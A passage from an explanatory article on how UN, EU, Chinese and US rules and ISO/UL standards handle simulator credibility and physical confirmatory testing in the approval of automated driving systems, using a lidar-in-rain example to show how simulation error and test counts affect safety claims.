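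The GTR requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system, write a safety case, monitor and report on its vehicles after release, and validate the ADS in simulation, on tracks and in the real world (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the text). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* adds that the manufacturer must show that its track and road tests are credible, as well as its simulators. This is sensible, since sprinklers that deliver the wrong rainfall can mislead a team as badly as a poor lidar model. A proposal of 10 June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, inserted a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, the set of linked programs that produces a simulated result.

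The assessor reviews this evidence and can then run confirmatory tests. Draft guidance catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs lets the assessor change starting conditions, parameter ranges or the assumed environment, as long as the changes are reasonable and the toolchain can handle them. Another proposal catalogued there would allow virtual confirmatory tests within the toolchain's scope. These would be a poor check on simulation assumptions, because a rerun in the manufacturer's own simulator would repeat any false ones.

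A physical confirmatory test could reveal such an error, but the GTR doesn't appear to require one in every case. Under the June proposal, the detailed provisions on confirmatory track tests apply when an assessor conducts such tests or is required to. *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering association SAE, would change the purpose of confirmatory tests from verifying that the manufacturer's testing is "trustworthy" to verifying that it is "accurate". It exempts real-world tests because nobody can replicate them precisely. The track is therefore the best place for an assessor to check a simulated result independently.

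Delegates are still working on the details. In September 2026 the UK pointed out that Regulation No. 185 lacks provisions for assessing some of its requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Delegates received a long guidance document in November, and a second phase of work covers credibility and testing, among other things. Japan wants that phase to consider end-to-end systems, whose behaviour can be hard to reproduce, making paired tests harder too. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

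### What makes a simulator credible in law

The European Commission had already included a full credibility assessment in its 2022 regulation. The manufacturer compiles a "simulation handbook" and keeps it up to date for as long as it uses the simulator. The table shows what the handbook must cover and how each item might apply to the rain example.

| Subject | What the manufacturer has to show | In the rain example |
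|---|---|---|
| Management | It has stored every version used for approval and can trace each result to a version | Each of the 100 passes names the version of the lidar model |
| People | The teams that validate and use the simulator have the right training | The users know that engineers calibrated the lidar model in light rain |
| Stated use | The purpose of the test and the range of conditions the model covers | Adults on foot, in up to 10 millimetres of rain per hour |
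| Assumptions | Why it made them and how they limit the simulator | Clean sensor cover, steady rain |
| Data | The origin, coverage and quality of the measurements | Whether they include dark, wet coats |
| Verification | The code and calculations are sound, and it knows which inputs matter most | Detection distance matters more than computing delay |
| Validation | Simulated results match physical tests closely enough | Distance of first detection, start of braking |
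| Uncertainty | How far the result could be wrong | A range of distances instead of a single 40-metre figure |

How thorough the assessment has to be depends on how severely people could be hurt and how much the simulated results influence the ADS. The assessment is compulsory for some tools, left to the assessor's discretion for others, and not required for the rest. If a simulator contains random elements, the manufacturer has to report how much the results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly. The Monza simulation would not have met the repeatability requirement, because it gave a different lap each time with unchanged settings.

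To validate the sensor model, the vehicle model or the whole toolchain, the manufacturer can compare simulated and real detection rates, speeds and positions over time, or events such as the start of braking. The regulation gives no figure for the correlation threshold, which is how closely the simulated and real values must agree. The manufacturer chooses the threshold and has to justify it for the purpose of the test.

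The uncertainty analysis connects this tolerance to safety. The manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, settings and structure, works out how it affects the result, and adds a safety margin where necessary. Suppose that, in 20 paired approaches to a dummy, the simulated lidar detects it an average of 2 metres farther away than the real lidar does, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. Allowing for two standard deviations, a simulated detection at 40 metres could correspond to a real one at only 35. A car that reacts in 0.6 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop within 35 metres from about 52 km/h. The manufacturer could therefore rely on simulated passes at 50 km/h but not at 60. In the regulation, the range within which a simulator may support an approval is its "envelope".

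These provisions are thorough, and a manufacturer that followed them carefully would probably catch the lidar error, but they have gaps. They require the manufacturer to document both calibration and validation, but don't expressly require different data for each. They also set no minimum number of physical runs. The authority must assess the manufacturer's documents, but can choose whether to carry out physical tests of the complete simulator. It is also not allowed to substitute its own judgement of the team's expertise for the manufacturer's.

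The same approach is spreading to driver assistance, where UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

### Europe's minimum list of physical tests

The EU doesn't allow a manufacturer to obtain approval by simulation alone, however credible the simulator. Simulation may support the safety argument, especially for scenarios that are difficult to stage, but it cannot replace a minimum set of physical tests that the authority conducts or witnesses. Some of them are:

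- Lane keeping: at least five minutes, including with another vehicle driving close alongside.
- Collision avoidance: a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist dummy at 15 km/h, among other targets.
- Following: a vehicle ahead that brakes to a standstill at 6 metres per second squared or more.
- Harmless objects: a manhole lid or small branch, for which the car must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared.
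- Cut-ins: some in which the car can avoid a collision and some in which it can't.

These tests take place on a track. On the road, the authority checks how the car handles situations such as junctions, roundabouts, traffic signals and roadworks. Tests outside the car's ODD don't apply. The limit on braking for harmless objects addresses violent false braking, which has injured test drivers and which collision-only criteria miss.

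The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, so a manufacturer can't prepare for one known test. Dummies must match real road users in the characteristics relevant to the sensors, and the track must match the ODD in characteristics such as friction. If the ODD includes rain, the tests should cover different weather, but the list of tests gives no rainfall figure and doesn't specify a test with a pedestrian in rain. For conditions the authority doesn't test, the manufacturer has to demonstrate safety by other means, often simulation.

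The list also doesn't specify how many times to repeat each test. At 95% confidence, one run without a failure rules out only failure probabilities above 95%, and ten such runs rule out only those above 26%. The required tests can expose a badly designed system or a large error in a simulator, but they can't measure a small risk.

Such tests are far too short to show that a vehicle meets the overall safety target. The regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service and situation. It suggests an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the zero-failure formula, showing this directly would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 1.2 billion km at an average of 40 km/h. The manufacturer therefore has to rely largely on its safety argument, and simulation is likely to supply much of the evidence.

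After release, the manufacturer has to report serious crashes without delay and certain other events, such as driving outside the ODD, within a month. Each year it has to show that the vehicles' performance is consistent with the pre-release assessment. This annual requirement is potentially the regulation's strongest check on simulation, because it covers assumptions that nobody thought to test. If the manufacturer's simulations had predicted one hard-braking event per 10,000 km and the fleet recorded five, it would have to explain the difference. The check is much weaker if the manufacturer made only broad predictions before approval.

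The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) publishes guidance on interpreting the regulation, with an appendix on simulator credibility. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) is an additional volume on approval tests and the operational design domain (ODD).

The EU currently allows a manufacturer to register no more than 1,500 vehicles of any one driverless type per year. In March 2026 it amended its rules to prepare for lifting that limit for automated valet parking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps valet parking speed at 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid colliding with anyone who enters its path in the direction of driving. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp.

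The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for these tests, but the manufacturer specifies the test object, which the amendment defines as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. If a system can't detect a crawling toddler, a test with that object would not reveal the problem. The authority would have to compare the object with the people likely to be in a car park.

### China's standard scenarios

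China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026. It builds on the GTR, to which China contributed test data and dozens of technical proposals. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the industry ministry planned to set more detailed requirements than the GTR does for Level 3 systems, which can hand control back to a driver, and Level 4 systems, which need no driver within their ODD.

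*Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* ("First global automated driving regulation adopted"; 王, 2026) described the standard while it was awaiting approval. The standard sets clearer safety baselines for each level and adds standardised test scenarios to the UN's multi-pillar approach.

Standard scenarios make results comparable. If every manufacturer has to handle the same cut-in at the same speeds, an authority can see which cars do worse, and can compare each manufacturer's simulated result with the track result for the same case. But manufacturers can overfit both the car and the simulator to published scenarios. Sifakis's objection, that nobody knows when a set of tests has covered every dangerous situation, applies to an official list as much as to a company's own. The EU's practice of letting the authority vary the parameters reduces overfitting, but makes results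 somewhat less comparable.

### The United States: evidence after release

The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. No federal standard sets a driving test for an ADS or requires a manufacturer to validate its simulator. NHTSA collects crash reports and can investigate defects and seek recalls, as it has with Waymo. States can add their own conditions, such as California's permit requirements.

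The main federal step on ADS validation in 2026 was a consultation on updating NHTSA's voluntary guidance. It opened on 31 July, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a document NHTSA gave the UN group. The possible chapters include safety cases, monitoring after release, and "verification and validation with advanced testing methodologies". Comments are open until 31 July 2027, and NHTSA may extend the period, so the final guidance, which will also be voluntary, is probably some way off.

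The United States also helped to write the GTR, and its delegate said in January that the country intended to publish the draft for public comment. The GTR could fit a self-certification system. One of the June changes replaced a reference to the "approval authority" with the more neutral "assessment". Australia, which doesn't issue type approvals either, welcomed the recognition of its position.

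Self-certification has allowed US companies to build a large record of driverless operation early, and Waymo's injury figures are better evidence of its overall safety than any approval test could be. But the public may discover a false assumption before regulators do. The school bus errors in Austin, for instance, arose in a specific, foreseeable situation that a regulator could have tested before release.

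### What the voluntary standards add

The ISO and UL standards have no legal force unless a regulator or a contract refers to them, but they shape what engineers and assessors expect. The EU regulation, for instance, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and the earlier version of ISO 21448.

ISO 21448 is most useful for unknown scenarios. The developer first sets an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one hazardous event per 10 million km. From this it derives a validation target, which might be 30 million km of representative driving without such an event. It then chooses and justifies a mix of methods, including road tests and simulation. The standard does not specify how many simulated kilometres equal one real kilometre. A developer that wants to cover 29 of the 30 million km in simulation has to argue that the simulator includes the causes of real failures, which is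 hardest to show for unknown causes.

Before release, the developer also has to plan how it will monitor vehicles in operation. It has to reassess the risk, and act if necessary, if a new triggering condition appears or if traffic or the law changes. A simulated result can therefore be corrected throughout the vehicle's life.

ISO 34502 offers guidance on choosing test scenarios. It groups critical scenarios by whether the difficulty comes from perception, traffic or vehicle control, which helps a team see which simulator models a scenario depends on. An informative (non-binding) annex covers qualifying virtual test platforms. According to BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the framework leaves out misuse, the interface between people and the system, and cybersecurity, and applies only to limited-access highways. It therefore does not cover a city robotaxi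 that has to avoid pedestrians.

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of complete Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It developed from the industry guide by Wood and colleagues and addresses faults, performance limitations and cybersecurity together, while other standards treat them separately. This matters for field tests because a fault, a performance limitation or a cyberattack can each cause a late detection.

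UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases. It lists topics that the argument has to address, including the validity of simulations, and calls for independent assessment and safety performance indicators. It does not set an acceptable level of risk or a minimum test mileage. An assessor can use it to identify that a developer has offered no evidence for its lidar model, but not to decide whether a 5-metre error is acceptable.

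### From the UN method to a working procedure

The UN method does not specify which scenarios a manufacturer should run or how to combine the results. Op den Camp and de Gelder, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, try to fill this gap with a procedure in which the manufacturer describes the ODD and searches several scenario databases through a single interface. The manufacturer then assigns each test to simulation, track or road, runs it, and checks whether the tests cover the ODD.

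The evidence a manufacturer has to provide depends on the type of requirement. For a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, the manufacturer provides a table of every test and its result. For a general requirement, such as avoiding all reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, the manufacturer also has to argue which collisions fit that description. For a "soft" requirement, such as keeping a stable position in the lane, the manufacturer describes the car's behaviour and the authority makes spot checks.

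They estimate the overall risk by multiplying exposure, crash probability and severity for each scenario and adding up the results. Exposure comes from data on real driving, while the crash probability can come from simulation. A false assumption about the lidar in that simulation would therefore directly affect the final risk figure.

Op den Camp and de Gelder argue that test results have value only if the manufacturer has validated its tools, including the scenario databases, the proving-ground targets and the simulator's sensor models. But they treat the method of validation as outside the paper's scope, and they don't set acceptance criteria. Their procedure therefore helps a manufacturer choose what to simulate, but it doesn't show whether the simulator is accurate enough.

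### How close is close enough?

The argument for leaving the threshold to the developer and assessor is that the acceptable error depends on how the simulator is used. A regulator that allowed errors of up to 3 metres in stopping position would reject a simulator with a 5-metre error even where the car stops with 14 metres to spare. It would accept one with a 0.7-metre error in the earlier near miss, although that error was enough to turn a pass into a collision. A fixed measure would also give engineers a reason to improve the score instead of the simulator, and it might not suit the next generation of sensors.

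The manufacturer has a commercial interest in a generous tolerance. Under the EU rules, it should set this threshold during its analysis, before validation, but the authority doesn't examine the documents until the assessment, when the results may already be known. An assessor who thinks the tolerance is too wide has no official figure to cite. Participants in the Swedish track-test project raised the same problem with existing frameworks. Under the 1958 agreement, a lenient authority's approval can also count in other countries.

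UN delegates have had the same difficulty in a wider debate about letting manufacturers of ordinary vehicles replace some physical tests with virtual ones. According to GlobalAutoRegs, participants at a workshop discussed two proposals, one from Britain and the European Commission, based on Regulation No. 185, and one from the carmakers' association OICA. They did not settle the questions of credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, and suggested meeting again in January.

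The arguments against a universal tolerance are convincing, but they don't justify leaving the whole procedure unspecified. Regulators could require the manufacturer to derive its threshold from the margin in each scenario and submit that threshold before the physical runs. They could also require separate data for calibration and validation, and separate counts of missed failures and false alarms.

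Regulators could also set a minimum number of paired tests. If an assessor picked 29 simulated passes at random from the simulator's stated range and the vehicle also passed all 29 on the track, the manufacturer could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of such simulated passes were false. That rate would be much too high for a rare but deadly scenario, so the regulator could ask for 299 simulated passes, all confirmed on the track, to bring the figure down to 1%.

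Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a legal form that would suit such figures, called acceptable means of compliance. An authority publishes a procedure that it will accept, and a manufacturer may use a different one if it demonstrates equivalent safety. The published procedure would give assessors a standard to cite when they refuse a submission.
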